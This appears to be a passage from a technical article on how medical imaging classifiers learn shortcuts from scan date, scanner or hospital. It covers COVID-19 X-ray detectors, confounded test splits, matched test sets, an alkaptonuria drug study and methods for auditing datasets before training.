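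- **Hospital procedures.** Staff may have positioned infected patients differently. The researchers excluded 101 images for being side views or having rectangular artefacts, and 98 of those were COVID-19 images. Something about how staff took or stored the images had evidently differed between the classes.
- **Software and wear.** Updates and ageing detectors could also have changed the images.

None of this proves that the network relied on when the images were taken. It could have reached 0.95 partly or mainly from real signs of disease, and the researchers did not test it at other hospitals. The most useful check would be running it on uninfected patients X-rayed in 2020 on the same machines. If it produced many more false positives for them than for similar patients from 2019, it would probably be using something that had changed with the pandemic.

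The dates of the positive images are a little uncertain. The preprint gives December 2019 to April 2020, but the journal version, *COVID-19 classification of X-ray images using deep neural networks* (2021), gives March to August 2020. The controls predate the pandemic in both versions.

### Looking for COVID-19 in 2012

A detector that finds COVID-19 in an X-ray from 2012 must be wrong. In *Was there COVID-19 back in 2012?*, Banerjee, Sinha and colleagues (2020) used this idea to test COVID-Net and CoroNet, two public detectors trained on COVIDx with developer-reported accuracies of about 93%. They ran both detectors on three older collections and on 4,176 X-rays taken at Emory Healthcare hospitals in the US between January and May 2020.

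| Images | Dates | COVID-Net: share flagged | CoroNet: share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 1992–2015 | 0.5% | 0.02% |
| CheXpert | 2002–2017 | 55.3% | 1.3% |
| MIMIC-CXR, from Boston | 2011–2016 | 23.4% | 0.6% |
| Emory, negative | 2020 | 61% | 9.1% |
| Emory, positive | 2020 | 61.4% | 6.3% |

In the first four rows every flag is a false alarm. The paper prints 0.06% for CoroNet on MIMIC-CXR, but its counts give 0.6%.

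At Emory, COVID-Net flagged infected and uninfected patients equally often, so its results gave almost no information about who was infected. CoroNet flagged a slightly smaller share of the infected patients. Its false-alarm rates on the older collections were low because it rarely flagged anyone, and a program that never flagged a patient would have had no false alarms at all.

COVID-Net's false-alarm rate was 0.5% on ChestX-ray14 and 55.3% on CheXpert. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the rates differ because the two collections contain different mixes of lung disease. A simpler explanation is that COVIDx took its controls from ChestX-ray14, so COVID-Net had learned to classify images that looked like those in ChestX-ray14 as negative. Memorising the training images can't explain the whole result, because even if COVID-Net had correctly rejected all 30,000 images in the subset from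 which COVIDx drew, its false-alarm rate on the rest would still be only about 0.6%.

A major strength of the test is that its labels don't need to be checked. The Emory labels are less certain because an image counted as negative if the patient had no positive laboratory test within three days of it, so some patients labeled negative may have been infected.

But the test is valid only if the images were taken before the disease existed or before it reached the place where they were taken. It measures only false alarms, not missed cases. The images should also come from sources not used in training.

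Even then, a low false-alarm rate on old images is weak evidence, because a model trained on old controls would also produce one if it had learned to detect when an image was taken. A rule that flagged every image from 2020 onwards and no earlier ones would raise no false alarms in any of the three older collections, but it would flag every uninfected patient at Emory.

A high false-alarm rate, such as COVID-Net's on CheXpert, shows that the model is unfit for patients like those, but not why. Other lung infections can look like COVID-19, and most of the false alarms on CheXpert involved cloudy areas in the lungs or fluid around them. Banerjee and colleagues suspected that COVID-Net also relied on tubes and other support devices. But if the caption of their table is right, the model flagged 52.7% of the CheXpert images with such devices, slightly below the 55.3% it flagged in the whole collection.

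Both detectors produced more false positives on Emory's 2020 images than on any older collection. This would be expected if they had learned to associate recent images with disease, but Emory's patients and hospitals also differed from those in the older collections.

### Looking for differences without the dates

By 2021, a systematic review had found none of more than 300 models from 2020 suitable for detecting or diagnosing COVID-19 from standard medical images, as Healthcare in Europe reported in *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis*. Garcia Santa Cruz, Bossa and colleagues (2021), in *Public Covid-19 X-ray datasets and their impact on model bias*, identified over a hundred public datasets, but only nine had enough documentation to assess bias properly. Most of the datasets used in 201 journal papers were not among the nine.

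Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, developed a method that needs only the images and their diagnoses, not dates or machine names. A "detective" is a network trained to recognise one property of an image, either sharpness or contrast, and not to detect disease.

To train one, they took 46,894 normal X-rays from MIMIC-CXR and randomly split them in half. They altered either the sharpness or the contrast of one half and trained the network to tell the halves apart. Because every X-ray was normal and the split was random, the alteration was the only systematic difference the network could learn.

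Each classifier then had to pass two tests on images from Henry Ford Health in the US, where infected and uninfected patients came from the same hospitals and the same months of 2020. In the first test, the classifiers should not have been able to separate the two groups using the unaltered images, and their AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56. In the second, the researchers altered the sharpness or contrast of one group's images, and the classifiers separated the groups perfectly.

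They then ran the certified detectives on other COVID-19 datasets:

| Dataset | AUC from sharpness | AUC from contrast |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| University of Wisconsin | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Valencia, both classes from 2020 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| MIDRC, a collection from many institutions | 0.45 | 0.53 |

A network trained on nothing about COVID-19 could thus separate COVIDx's patients from its controls about as well as many diagnostic models separate sick from healthy. Zhang and colleagues consider the other three datasets free of these shortcuts. That is broadly fair, but the detective networks' scores can't rule out small differences, since they reached 0.56 on the Henry Ford images used as the clean standard.

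The researchers also trained one diagnostic model on COVIDx and another on the Henry Ford images, which came from patients in one period and one hospital system. The COVIDx model had an internal AUC of 1.00, but only 0.57 to 0.61 on the three other datasets. The Henry Ford model had a lower internal AUC of 0.78, but did much better on the same three datasets, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.79.

The two training sets differed in more than sharpness and contrast, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the COVIDx model's failure came from those two properties. A detective's output also doesn't show whether a difference in sharpness came from a newer machine, a software update or image compression in a journal's PDF. A detective finds only the kind of difference it was trained to detect, so it would miss the side markers and shoulder positions that DeGrave and colleagues found.

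## Test designs that hide or expose the problem

The fourth premise is that ordinary tests miss the fault because their images have the same association between class and acquisition period as the training images. This happened with the COVID-19 model trained on COVIDx. Other ways of choosing test images can expose the fault, though each misses some problems.

### Why a random split copies the association

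Suppose a developer sets aside a random fifth of the invented dataset for testing. On average, the 2,000 test images include 80 rare-class images from the old scanner and 20 from the new one, and 190 common-class images from the old scanner and 1,710 from the new one. The full dataset has the same proportions, so the rule that flags every old-scanner image still has an AUC of 0.85.

More images would only give a more precise estimate of the same misleading figure. The usual refinements don't help either. Stratifying by diagnosis gives the training and test sets the same share of rare-class images, but doesn't change the mix of scanners within each class. Keeping all of a patient's images on one side of the split stops the model from recognising patients, but it can still recognise scanners. Cross-validation repeats the same error in every round.

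Soneson, Gerster and Delorenzi (2014), in *Batch Effect Confounding Leads to Strong Bias in Performance Estimates*, measured how large this error can become. They studied gene expression, the activity of thousands of genes in a tissue sample, rather than images. Laboratories process samples in batches, and the measurements shift with the time and conditions of processing, much as images change with the acquisition period.

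The researchers took real measurements from a cancer trial and divided the samples into two equal groups, representing patients and controls. They assigned each sample to one of two batches and altered the measurements of many genes to imitate a batch effect. With no confounding, each group was split evenly between the batches. With intermediate and strong confounding, each group came increasingly from one batch, and with full confounding, it came entirely from one. They compared the cross-validated error of four kinds of classifier with the error on new, balanced data without a batch effect.

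In the first simulations, no gene truly differed between the groups, so no classifier could do better than guessing. The average error on the new data was close to 50% at every level of confounding. The cross-validated error was also close to 50% without confounding, but it fell as confounding increased and reached zero at full confounding, even though the classifiers had learned nothing about the groups.

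Cross-validation was less biased when some genes did differ between the groups. It had no visible bias at the intermediate level of confounding and was misleading only when the confounding was stronger. This limits the fourth premise, because a random split overstates performance to the extent that the model gains from the batch, and a model with a good real signal may gain little from a weak link between batch and group.

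Cross-validation remained unreliable when Soneson and colleagues applied ComBat, a standard program for removing batch effects, to the whole training dataset before splitting it. When the data contained no real signal, the cross-validated error was still too low at the intermediate and strong levels of confounding, and often far too high at the full level. At the full level, the two batches were the same as the two groups, so ComBat had made each gene's average roughly equal in the two groups. If a gene happened to be higher in patients among the training samples, it therefore had to be lower in patients among the held-out samples, and the classifier tended to get those samples wrong.

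Earlier work found that predictions carry over fairly well from one batch to another when batch and outcome are not heavily confounded. In one experiment, statisticians grouped breast tumour samples into batches by the date a laboratory had processed them, and trained classifiers to predict whether a tumour had oestrogen receptors. When both batches had a similar mix of tumours, training on one and testing on the other lowered median accuracy by at most six percentage points.

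The statisticians then made the confounding complete by taking every receptor-negative training sample from one batch and every receptor-positive one from the other. The test samples covered all four combinations of batch and receptor status. Accuracy was highest in the two combinations that the classifiers had trained on and much lower in the other two. A test set split at random from the training data would have contained only the first two combinations, so the drop in accuracy would have been missed.

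### Choosing test images from a later period

The hypothetical model that used both the scanner and a real sign of disease shows how much the choice of test images matters. It flags any patient whose predicted risk is above 10%, and its AUC is 0.70 among patients scanned on the same machine.

| Test images | AUC | Rare cases flagged | Common cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.90 | 80% | 10% |
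| Later images, all from the new scanner | 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
| Another hospital, same link between scanner and disease | 0.90 | 80% | 10% |
| Another hospital, half on each scanner, no link | 0.60 | 50% | 50% |
| Matched test set, 80% old scanner in both classes | 0.64 | 80% | 80% |

A temporal split trains the model on earlier images and tests it on later ones, much as a hospital would use it. This split exposes the shortcut if the training years contain the association and the test years don't. In the second row, the developer trained on every old-scanner image and half of the new-scanner ones, then tested on the other half. The model had learned to rely on the scanner and missed every case in the test period.

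The result of a temporal split depends on the cutoff date. If the developer splits the data on the day the hospital replaced its scanner, the training set contains only images from the old machine, and the model can't learn to associate the scanner with the disease. Its AUC will be 0.70 both before and after the cutoff, so it will look stable. But developers like to use all their data for the final model, and once they retrain on all 10,000 images, the model will have a shortcut that the temporal split never tested.

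A temporal split can also preserve the association. If a hospital ran two machines side by side for ten years and always sent suspected cases to the older one, the link between machine and suspected disease would be the same in the early and late images. If performance falls in the later period, the cause may be a change in the disease, its treatment or the labels.

### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

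Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, split their data by hospital. Their tissue slides came from over 3,000 patients with six types of cancer in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large US collection from many institutions. Networks could recognise the contributing site with an average AUC of 0.96 or higher in every cancer type. The average AUC stayed above 0.85 when the researchers standardised the colours of the slides.

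They then trained networks to predict 58 patient and tumour characteristics, using two kinds of threefold cross-validation. The standard kind spread each site's slides over all three groups, or folds. The other kind, which they call preserved-site cross-validation, kept each site's slides in a single fold, so no network was tested on a site it had trained on.

Keeping sites whole makes it hard to balance the classes, because one site may hold most of the positive cases. Howard and colleagues treated this as an optimisation problem. A simple version assigns whole sites to k folds so as to minimise

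Σ (n_fc − N_c / k)²

where n_fc is the number of patients of class c in fold f, N_c is the total number in that class, and the sum runs over all folds and classes. The expression is zero when every fold has an equal share of each class. Their program matched the balance of ordinary cross-validation for 32 of the 58 characteristics and left meaningful imbalances in seven, all in colorectal cancer. For one of those, a single fold held over three quarters of the patients with a known result.

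The AUC was lower by 0.069 on average when each site's data stayed in a single fold. Of the 56 characteristics that networks could predict under standard cross-validation, 51 had a lower AUC and 20 were no longer detectable. In breast cancer, the AUC for predicting a patient's genetic ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507. The AUC changed little or not at all for characteristics with an obvious effect on the tissue, such as tumour grade.

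Slides from the University of Chicago help explain the drop for ancestry. Chicago was the only breast cancer site where most patients had African ancestry. Networks trained with standard cross-validation wrongly predicted African ancestry for Chicago's European patients more often than networks trained without Chicago slides. The former had apparently learned what Chicago's slides looked like, although this comparison rests on only 20 patients, three of them European.

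The 20 lost characteristics may not all have been shortcuts. Some were rare mutations, for which chance alone can change the AUC considerably. A real biological pattern that occurs at only one site would also disappear.

The study measured site rather than date, but the same procedure would work for acquisition periods if a dataset had several, each with images of both classes. With only two periods, it is the same as splitting the data at the date the scanner was replaced, and has the same weakness. Under complete confounding it can't work, because leaving out one period leaves out one of the classes.

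Testing at a new hospital changes the scanner, patients, staff and labels at once, so a sharp fall in AUC doesn't identify the cause. A high AUC is also hard to interpret, because some shortcuts still work at the new hospital, as they did for COVID-19. In the table above, the same model has an AUC of 0.90 at one outside hospital and 0.60 at another. The hospitals differ only in whether staff also send suspected cases to the old machine. To interpret an external result, readers therefore need a count of diagnoses by scanner and period at the new hospital, as in an audit of the training data.

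### Matching positives and negatives

In a matched test set, the positive and negative images have the same mix of periods and equipment, so knowing the scanner no longer helps predict the class. The random test set from the invented dataset had 80 old and 20 new rare-class images. To match them, the developer could keep all 190 old common-class images but only 47 of the 1,710 new ones, making about 80% of each class old. The scanner rule's AUC then drops to 0.5. The combined model scores 0.64, below the 0.70 it would get from the genuine sign alone, because relying on the scanner now only adds errors.

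The best worked example is the matched test set that Badgeley and colleagues built from their hip X-rays. They kept all 207 fracture images in the test set and looked for the most similar image without a fracture to pair with each, using each comparison image only once. They measured similarity with Gower's method, which averages the differences between two patients over all the variables. A difference in a number, such as age, counts as a fraction of that variable's range in the data, and a difference in category, such as scanner model, counts as 1.

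| How they chose the images without a fracture | Images in test set | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All available | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| At random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched by age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched by all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched by patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The random subset serves as a control, showing that shrinking the test set and balancing the classes did not lower the AUC. Matching by age and sex barely changed it either, so a developer who stopped there would have concluded that the network was sound. The AUC fell to chance, with a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, only after the researchers also matched for symptoms and hospital variables.

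Another of their results supports the same conclusion. The hospital variables predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89 without the X-ray, and adding the image brought no improvement. The variables included the study date, so this is one of the few matched tests that account for time, though it does not separate the effect of time from that of the other variables.

A good detector can pass a matched test. Badgeley and colleagues applied the method to a hip fracture model that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. That model first cropped the image to the hip joint and then analyzed it at much higher resolution. Its training data also had a higher fracture rate, at 12% rather than 3%. The test was less strict, however, because the researchers had fewer variables to match on in Australia.

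Matching has a drawback when a variable carries real medical information, as age does for hip fractures. The matched AUC measures what the image adds for patients who are otherwise alike, while an unmatched test within one period measures how well the model sorts the patients who actually arrive. Matching only on scanner and year usually avoids this problem and is a reasonable first step.

A developer who can't spare images for matching can calculate the AUC separately for each scanner or year. Sensitivity also needs to be calculated separately, because the combined model has the same AUC on both machines but misses every case on the new one.

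### Too few rare cases to test

All of these designs divide the rare class into smaller groups, and the group that matters most is usually the smallest. A random fifth of the invented dataset has only 20 rare-class images from the new scanner. If a model detects 16 of them, its sensitivity is 80%, but the uncertainty is large. Wilson's formula, a common choice for small samples, gives the 95% interval for a proportion p out of n cases as

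(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 16 out of 20, the interval is 58% to 92%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model misses one patient in twelve or two in five. The interval narrows to 71% to 87% for 80 out of 100, and to 76% to 84% for 320 out of 400. Adding more common-class images does not narrow the interval.

Comparing the two scanners is even harder. With 80 rare cases from the old scanner and 20 from the new, and a true sensitivity of 80% on both, chance could produce a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. Small test sets can still reveal a gross failure. If the model finds none of the 20 cases from the new scanner, the upper end of the confidence interval for its sensitivity is only 16%, which is low enough to rule out clinical use.

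A temporal split can leave the test set with no positive cases. If a hospital sees two cases of a disease a year on average, and they arrive independently, the chance of seeing none is about 14% (e⁻²) in a one-year test period and about 37% (e⁻¹) in a six-month one. Without positive cases, sensitivity and AUC are undefined, and the developer can measure only specificity.

Cross-validation makes better use of rare images because each one serves as a test image once. All 100 rare-class images from the new scanner would then count towards the estimate, instead of 20. The developer should still report the results by cell, since pooling them would reintroduce the association. Several images of one patient provide less information than the same number of images from different patients, and the formula above does not account for this.

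The matched hip fracture test had 207 positives, and its interval for the AUC was still 12 points wide. With a tenth as many fractures and controls, the interval would have been roughly three times as wide, from about 0.33 to 0.71, which is too wide to tell a useless network from one that had kept most of its performance.

### A hidden drug effect, or the date?

A study of alkaptonuria had a rare class, a long collection period and a surprising result. Alkaptonuria is an inherited disease that affects about one in 250,000 newborns and causes homogentisic acid to build up in the body, which damages the spine and large joints. The drug nitisinone blocks the acid's production.

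Flaharty, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Study of Alkaptonuria Spinal Disease Assesses Global and Regional Severity*, used X-rays of the neck and lower back taken at the clinical centre of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between January 2003 and May 2023. They mainly aimed to grade spinal damage, but they also trained networks to tell whether a patient was taking nitisinone. About 80 of the 409 sets of X-rays came from patients taking the drug. Everyone in the dataset had alkaptonuria, so the rare class is the treated patients.

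Experts know of no sign of the drug on an X-ray. Twelve geneticists and radiologists responded to a survey in which each judged 20 images, half of them from treated patients. On average they were right 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, while the networks were right 77% of the time.

On the complete test sets, the networks' accuracy was 83% for the neck and 87% for the lower back. Answering "untreated" every time would have given 64%, because 39 of the 61 test images came from untreated patients. The neck network recognised about 15 of the 22 treated images (68%). The Wilson interval for that rate is 47% to 84%, and the true uncertainty is larger because many patients had several X-rays. The networks had probably detected some difference between treated and untreated images, but how reliably they did so is uncertain.

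Flaharty and colleagues looked for confounders and found no statistically significant difference between treated and untreated patients in age, sex or severity. The difference closest to significance was in lower-back severity, which averaged 25.3 points out of 30 in treated patients and 23.3 in untreated ones (p = 0.08). Patients whom the networks classified correctly had taken the drug for 3.0 years on average, compared with 2.0 years for those they misclassified, but this difference was not significant either.

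Neither the paper nor its supplement reports a comparison of acquisition dates or scanners. The paper does say that equipment varied over the 20 years, and that this might have made subtle features harder to recognise. But if treated patients tended to come from particular years, the same variation could have made the task easier.

The biological explanation is reasonable. When the researchers covered parts of the neck images to see which ones affected the score, the important areas often included the larynx, ligaments and cartilage. These tissues are rich in collagen, where homogentisic acid accumulates, so the drug might change how they calcify. *Harliku (nitisinone)*, a review of the drug's US approval, reports that in a four-year trial it cut the acid in patients' urine by 99% but only modestly slowed joint damage. An effect that modest could leave traces in the images too faint for experts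 to notice.

However, covering parts of an image can't rule out confounding by acquisition date. A newer detector or a different exposure would change how soft tissue looks, including the larynx. A network's output could therefore depend on the correct region and still reflect which machine took the image.

Treatment and date were clearly linked at the British centre described in *Comparing nitisinone 2 mg and 10 mg in the treatment of alkaptonuria*, where nobody received the drug before 2012 and some of the controls were patients first seen between 2007 and 2011. Any link at the NIH was probably weaker. NIH's *Long-Term Clinical Trial of Nitisinone in Alkaptonuria* recruited patients from an existing study of the disease and assigned them to groups at random, so some treated and untreated patients must have had X-rays in the same years. But it is unclear whether treatment and date were linked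 in the NIH dataset, because it also includes X-rays from outside the trial and the published figures don't show how these were spread over time.

The researchers could first use the dates in the image files to calculate how well the year alone predicts treatment. The same calculation gave an AUC of 0.974 for the thermography images. If the new AUC is close to 0.5, a simple drift over the years can't explain the networks' success. If it is high, the researchers could compare treated and untreated patients from the same year and scanner, though the 22 treated test images may yield few pairs.

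A randomised trial would give a clearer answer. *Radiological evolution of spinal disease in alkaptonuria and the effect of nitisinone* (Imrich, Sedlakova and colleagues, 2022) describes one in which 69 patients received nitisinone and 69 received no treatment. All were due to have spine X-rays at the start and every year for four years. Because treatment was assigned at random, neither the date of an X-ray nor the scanner used should predict who received the drug.

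Researchers could train a new network on some of these patients and test it on the others, one visit at a time. Nobody had taken the drug at the first visit, so the AUC there should be about 0.5, and anything much higher would reveal a flaw in the test. If nitisinone leaves a visible trace, the AUC should rise at later visits. If the NIH networks had only recognised the period, the new network's AUC should stay near 0.5 at every visit. With cross-validation covering all 138 patients, chance would move the AUC by only about 0.10 in either direction, so an effect as large as the one reported at the NIH should be easy to see.

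## Auditing a dataset before a model is trained or deployed

The alkaptonuria study lacks a check of how well the year of an X-ray predicts treatment. This check needs only a list of dates and labels, so a team can run it before training anything, while the dataset is still easy to change. A full dataset audit repeats the check for every recorded attribute and also tests whether a network can recover each attribute from the pixels. It therefore covers the first two of the five premises, that diagnosis and acquisition period are correlated and that the period leaves traces in the image.

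Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have developed a detailed method for auditing datasets. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for images, and *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) extended it to text and tables under the name G-AUDIT. The G-AUDIT work has since appeared in *npj Digital Medicine*, according to ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026).

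### Measuring utility

Both versions measure an attribute's utility as mutual information, the average reduction in uncertainty about the diagnosis Y from learning the attribute A:

MI(A;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the diagnosis, meaning its uncertainty before the attribute is known. H(Y|A) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. With natural logarithms, these are the lowest average logarithmic losses a model can reach without and with the attribute. In the invented dataset they are 0.199 and 0.137, so the scanner's utility is the difference, 0.062. It would be zero if scanner and diagnosis were unrelated.

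Raw mutual information can be misleading in small samples. If 100 images are spread over 20 years, the mutual information between year and diagnosis averages roughly 0.1 even when the two are unrelated, because a handful of images per year rarely contains the same share of each class. That is more than the mutual information from the real link in the invented dataset. The researchers therefore subtract the amount expected by chance and scale the result by the entropies, so that 0 means no more than chance and 1 means the attribute fully determines the label.

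Even small values on this scale can matter. In a dataset with equal classes, a yes/no attribute that matches the diagnosis in 63% of the images in each class has a utility of only about 0.05.

### Why the diagnosis has to be held fixed

To measure detectability, Pavlak and colleagues train networks to predict the attribute from the image. They use k-fold cross-validation, usually with three groups, so that each image's prediction, Â, comes from a network that was not trained on that image.

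Comparing Â directly with A can give a false result, because a network may infer the attribute from the disease. Suppose the two scanners in the invented dataset produced identical images and the disease was unmistakable. A network that predicted "old scanner" whenever it detected the disease would be right for 89.5% of images and would identify the old scanner with an AUC of 0.64.

Pavlak and colleagues showed that networks can appear to detect an "invisible artefact", one that exists only in the labels. They used HAM10000, a public collection of close-up skin images, and kept 7,387 after removing repeated images of the same lesion. They labelled some images as containing the artefact, left the pixels unchanged, and varied how closely the label followed malignancy. Once the link was reasonably strong, networks predicted the artefact well above chance, so the AUC alone would have wrongly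 suggested that it was visible.

Conditional mutual information removes the error by comparing predictions with the attribute among images that share a diagnosis:

CMI(Â;A|Y) = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A,Y)

Among malignant lesions alone, malignancy no longer helps a network predict which images have the artefact. The 95% intervals for the measure within this group included zero at every strength of the link between malignancy and the artefact.

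A permutation test then checks whether a small positive value could be due to chance. The researchers swap attribute values between similar cases, which breaks any link between attribute and prediction that the diagnosis doesn't explain. They recalculate the measure for 1,000 shuffles and count the attribute as detectable if the measure's original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled values.

Holding the diagnosis fixed could hide real traces, so Pavlak and colleagues also added random noise to images regardless of diagnosis. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, the networks recognised it perfectly and the conditional measure was 0.997. At 0.01, the AUC fell to 0.71 and the measure to about 0.05, but the permutation test still detected the noise. At 0.001, neither the AUC nor the test clearly revealed it.

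They then tried 36 combinations of artefact and link strength. The test detected the artefact in 32 of them. The four it missed all involved light image compression, which had a negligible effect on malignancy classifiers. Among artefacts of equal utility, the more detectable ones caused larger drops in AUC, with rank correlations of 0.72 to 0.80. This is good evidence that utility and detectability together predict harm, though all the artefacts were artificial.

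G-AUDIT instead holds the diagnosis fixed by training a separate attribute predictor within each diagnosis. It then pools the predictions and calculates ordinary mutual information between the attribute A and its prediction Â. It replaces the permutation test with bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data.

Pooling the networks' predictions can reintroduce some of the error. If the scanners in the invented dataset were indistinguishable, the rare-class network might always predict "old" and the common-class network "new". Neither would have learned anything from the pixels, but their pooled predictions would have a mutual information of 0.062 with the scanner. This false signal can't exceed the attribute's utility, so it is small when utility is low. The conditional measure from Data AUDIT is safer for a dataset with a strong association between class and acquisition period.

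Holding the diagnosis fixed makes sense when the disease shapes the image, as with a tumour confirmed by biopsy. It can create a misleading association when the image or other input data determine the label. In Drenkow and colleagues' example of predicting death in hospital, patients who died without trauma wounds are more likely to have had a serious disease than those who died with them, even if wounds and disease are otherwise unrelated. A similar problem arises when a radiologist assigns labels by reading the same image. A team can calculate detectability with and without holding the diagnosis fixed, and investigate if the results differ much.

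### Turning utility into a worst case

A utility of 0.05 means little to a hospital, and Drenkow and colleagues warn that values are not easily comparable between datasets. They therefore offer an optional calibration, which estimates how much performance a model could lose:

1. Add an obvious mark, such as a watermark, to every positive image and no negative ones.
2. Weaken the link by reversing the mark on a random share of images, and train a disease model at each strength.
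3. Test each model on images with the same link as in training, and again on images where every negative has the mark and no positive does.
4. Plot the loss in AUC against the mark's utility, and read off the loss at the utility of the real attribute.

The reversed test is much harsher than a test at a clinic with no link between scanner and disease. In the invented dataset, the model that combined the scanner with a genuine sign had an AUC of 0.90 in development and 0.60 at a clinic with no link. Its AUC would be 0 if every sick patient had been scanned on the new machine and every healthy one on the old, because the model scores all old-scanner patients above all new-scanner ones.

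The calibration is best read as a rough upper limit on the damage, which may turn out smaller. It also covers only one attribute at a time, and several weak predictors can combine into a strong one. For example, hospital variables without the X-ray predicted hip fractures with an AUC of 0.89.

### The year of collection in skin-lesion images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the training images of ISIC 2019, a public skin-lesion dataset of 25,331 images. They excluded images with a missing attribute and do not report how many remained. They grouped the diagnoses into malignant and benign, resized the images to 224 × 224 pixels, and trained a fairly small network, ResNet18, to predict each attribute.

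| Attribute | Utility | Detectability | F1 score from a malignancy classifier's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 | 0.981 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 | 0.948 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 | 0.583 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 | 0.334 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 | 0.624 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 | 0.768 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 | 0.632 |

Year ranked first for utility, only slightly ahead of image height and width, which were both slightly more detectable. The gap between these three and the patient attributes was larger. Age, for example, had a utility of 0.035 but was hard to recover from the image. An audit limited to age, sex and skin colour, which fairness checks usually cover, would have missed the three most worrying attributes.

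The calibration used models trained with an artificial mark, and it gave a worst-case AUC loss of about 0.2 at the utilities of these attributes. Drenkow and colleagues did not measure any failure caused by a model relying on the year.

The last column comes from a separate experiment. The researchers trained a network to detect malignancy, froze it, and replaced its final layer with one that predicted the attribute. For year, the F1 score was 0.981, so features learned only to detect malignancy were enough to predict the year almost perfectly. As with the chest X-ray features that encoded a patient's sex, this doesn't prove that the network used the information to detect malignancy.

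The ISIC result is some of the most direct evidence that a network can recover a date from medical images. The year was far easier to recover in ISIC than in the melanoma slides, where Schmitt and colleagues compared years within one laboratory and one type of scanner. This is probably because ISIC images from different years also tend to come from different clinics and cameras. Drenkow and colleagues suggest the same explanation for why a network could still recover an image's original height and width after resizing.

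In an earlier audit of HAM10000, one of the collections merged into ISIC 2019, Pavlak and colleagues ranked data source as the most worrying attribute, ahead of skin type, rulers and ink markings. ICT&Health describes how data source can become linked to diagnosis in a dataset from two clinics. One clinic mainly treated patients at high risk of skin cancer, used a different camera and regularly placed rulers in its photographs. The other was a general dermatology practice with far fewer cancers. If two such clinics contributed images in different years, the year would identify the clinic.

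The team could then recalculate utility and detectability for year within each source. If both fell close to zero, the problem would be the mix of clinics, and collecting more years from the same clinics would not solve it. If they stayed high, the team would need to look for changes in equipment or patients within a clinic.

### What an audit can miss

An audit can check only recorded attributes. If the image files don't include the software version, no calculation can show that it differed between the scans of sick and healthy patients.

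A list of possible confounders helps a team decide what to look for. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) recommends a taxonomy that separates patient-level confounders, such as age and breast density, from environmental ones. Environmental confounders include visible objects, such as chest drains and pen marks, and effects of the imaging process, such as noise and scanner settings. Acquisition date can affect all of these, so a team that finds a link with date should check them one by one.

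Low detectability is less reassuring when it was measured with a small network on downsampled images, because such a network may miss a trace that a larger one would find at full resolution.

General quality-control software is no substitute for auditing a dataset. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, tested a tool called AutoQC, whose image-quality score identified only 34% of poor-quality images. It failed to recognise scratches and missing pixels, but identified all the poor-quality images without those faults. Detectors can develop missing pixels as they deteriorate, so a tool like this could overlook a sign of a detector's age.

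An attribute can have high utility and detectability without indicating a flaw in the dataset. For example, a patient's age may be visible in an image and also affect the risk of disease in any clinic. Someone with medical knowledge has to decide whether the link between the attribute and the disease will hold where doctors use the model.

A model may not use an attribute that an audit flags. To find out whether it does, the team has to train the model and test it, for example on a matched test set. The audit helps the team choose which attributes to match.

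### An audit in eight steps

The checks below start with those that take the least work, so a team can stop early if it finds a fault in the dataset that no later step could repair.

1. **Describe the intended clinic.** Write down which patients and machines the model will serve, and which links with the diagnosis should persist there. *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* gives a useful example: the frequency of a diagnosis may vary with patient age, but the choice of slide scanner should not.

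2. **Collect the attributes.** These include date, hospital, department, scanner model, software version and source collection. Check a sample by hand, because image files can be wrong. Selby and colleagues found that the series description gave the X-ray's view in only 56.5% of 22,274 files. Relying on it would have mislabelled a side view as a frontal one in 2.9% of the files that had this information.

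3. **Set the boundaries of each period.** Use the dates when the hospital replaced a scanner, updated its software or changed a procedure. Calendar years alone can put images from two different scanners in the same period.

4. **Count patients by diagnosis and period.** Counting images would give too much weight to people with many scans. Make a separate table for the test set, because the same association there could hide a shortcut.

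5. **Calculate how well the period alone predicts the diagnosis.** AUC is a better choice than phi when one class is rare. If there are many periods, estimate the rates on some patients and calculate the AUC on others, so that chance differences don't inflate it. Repeat the calculation within each hospital.

6. **Test whether a network can recover the period.** Train and test it within one diagnosis at a time, using the images exactly as the disease model will receive them, and keep all of a patient's images in the same fold. If the rare class is too small for training, train on common-class images and test on rare-class ones. Success would show that the trace does not depend on the disease.

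7. **Run a negative control.** Shuffle the periods among images with the same diagnosis and repeat step 6. The class-period association stays the same, but the pixels no longer carry any information about the period, so the network should do no better than chance.

8. **Decide what to do with the dataset.** Record the decision along with the counts, so that later users don't have to repeat the audit.

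The negative control is easy to skip, but it matters because detection tools can raise false alarms. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which combines many shortcut detectors for medical images, found that several of them reported a shortcut in every test on data that contained none.

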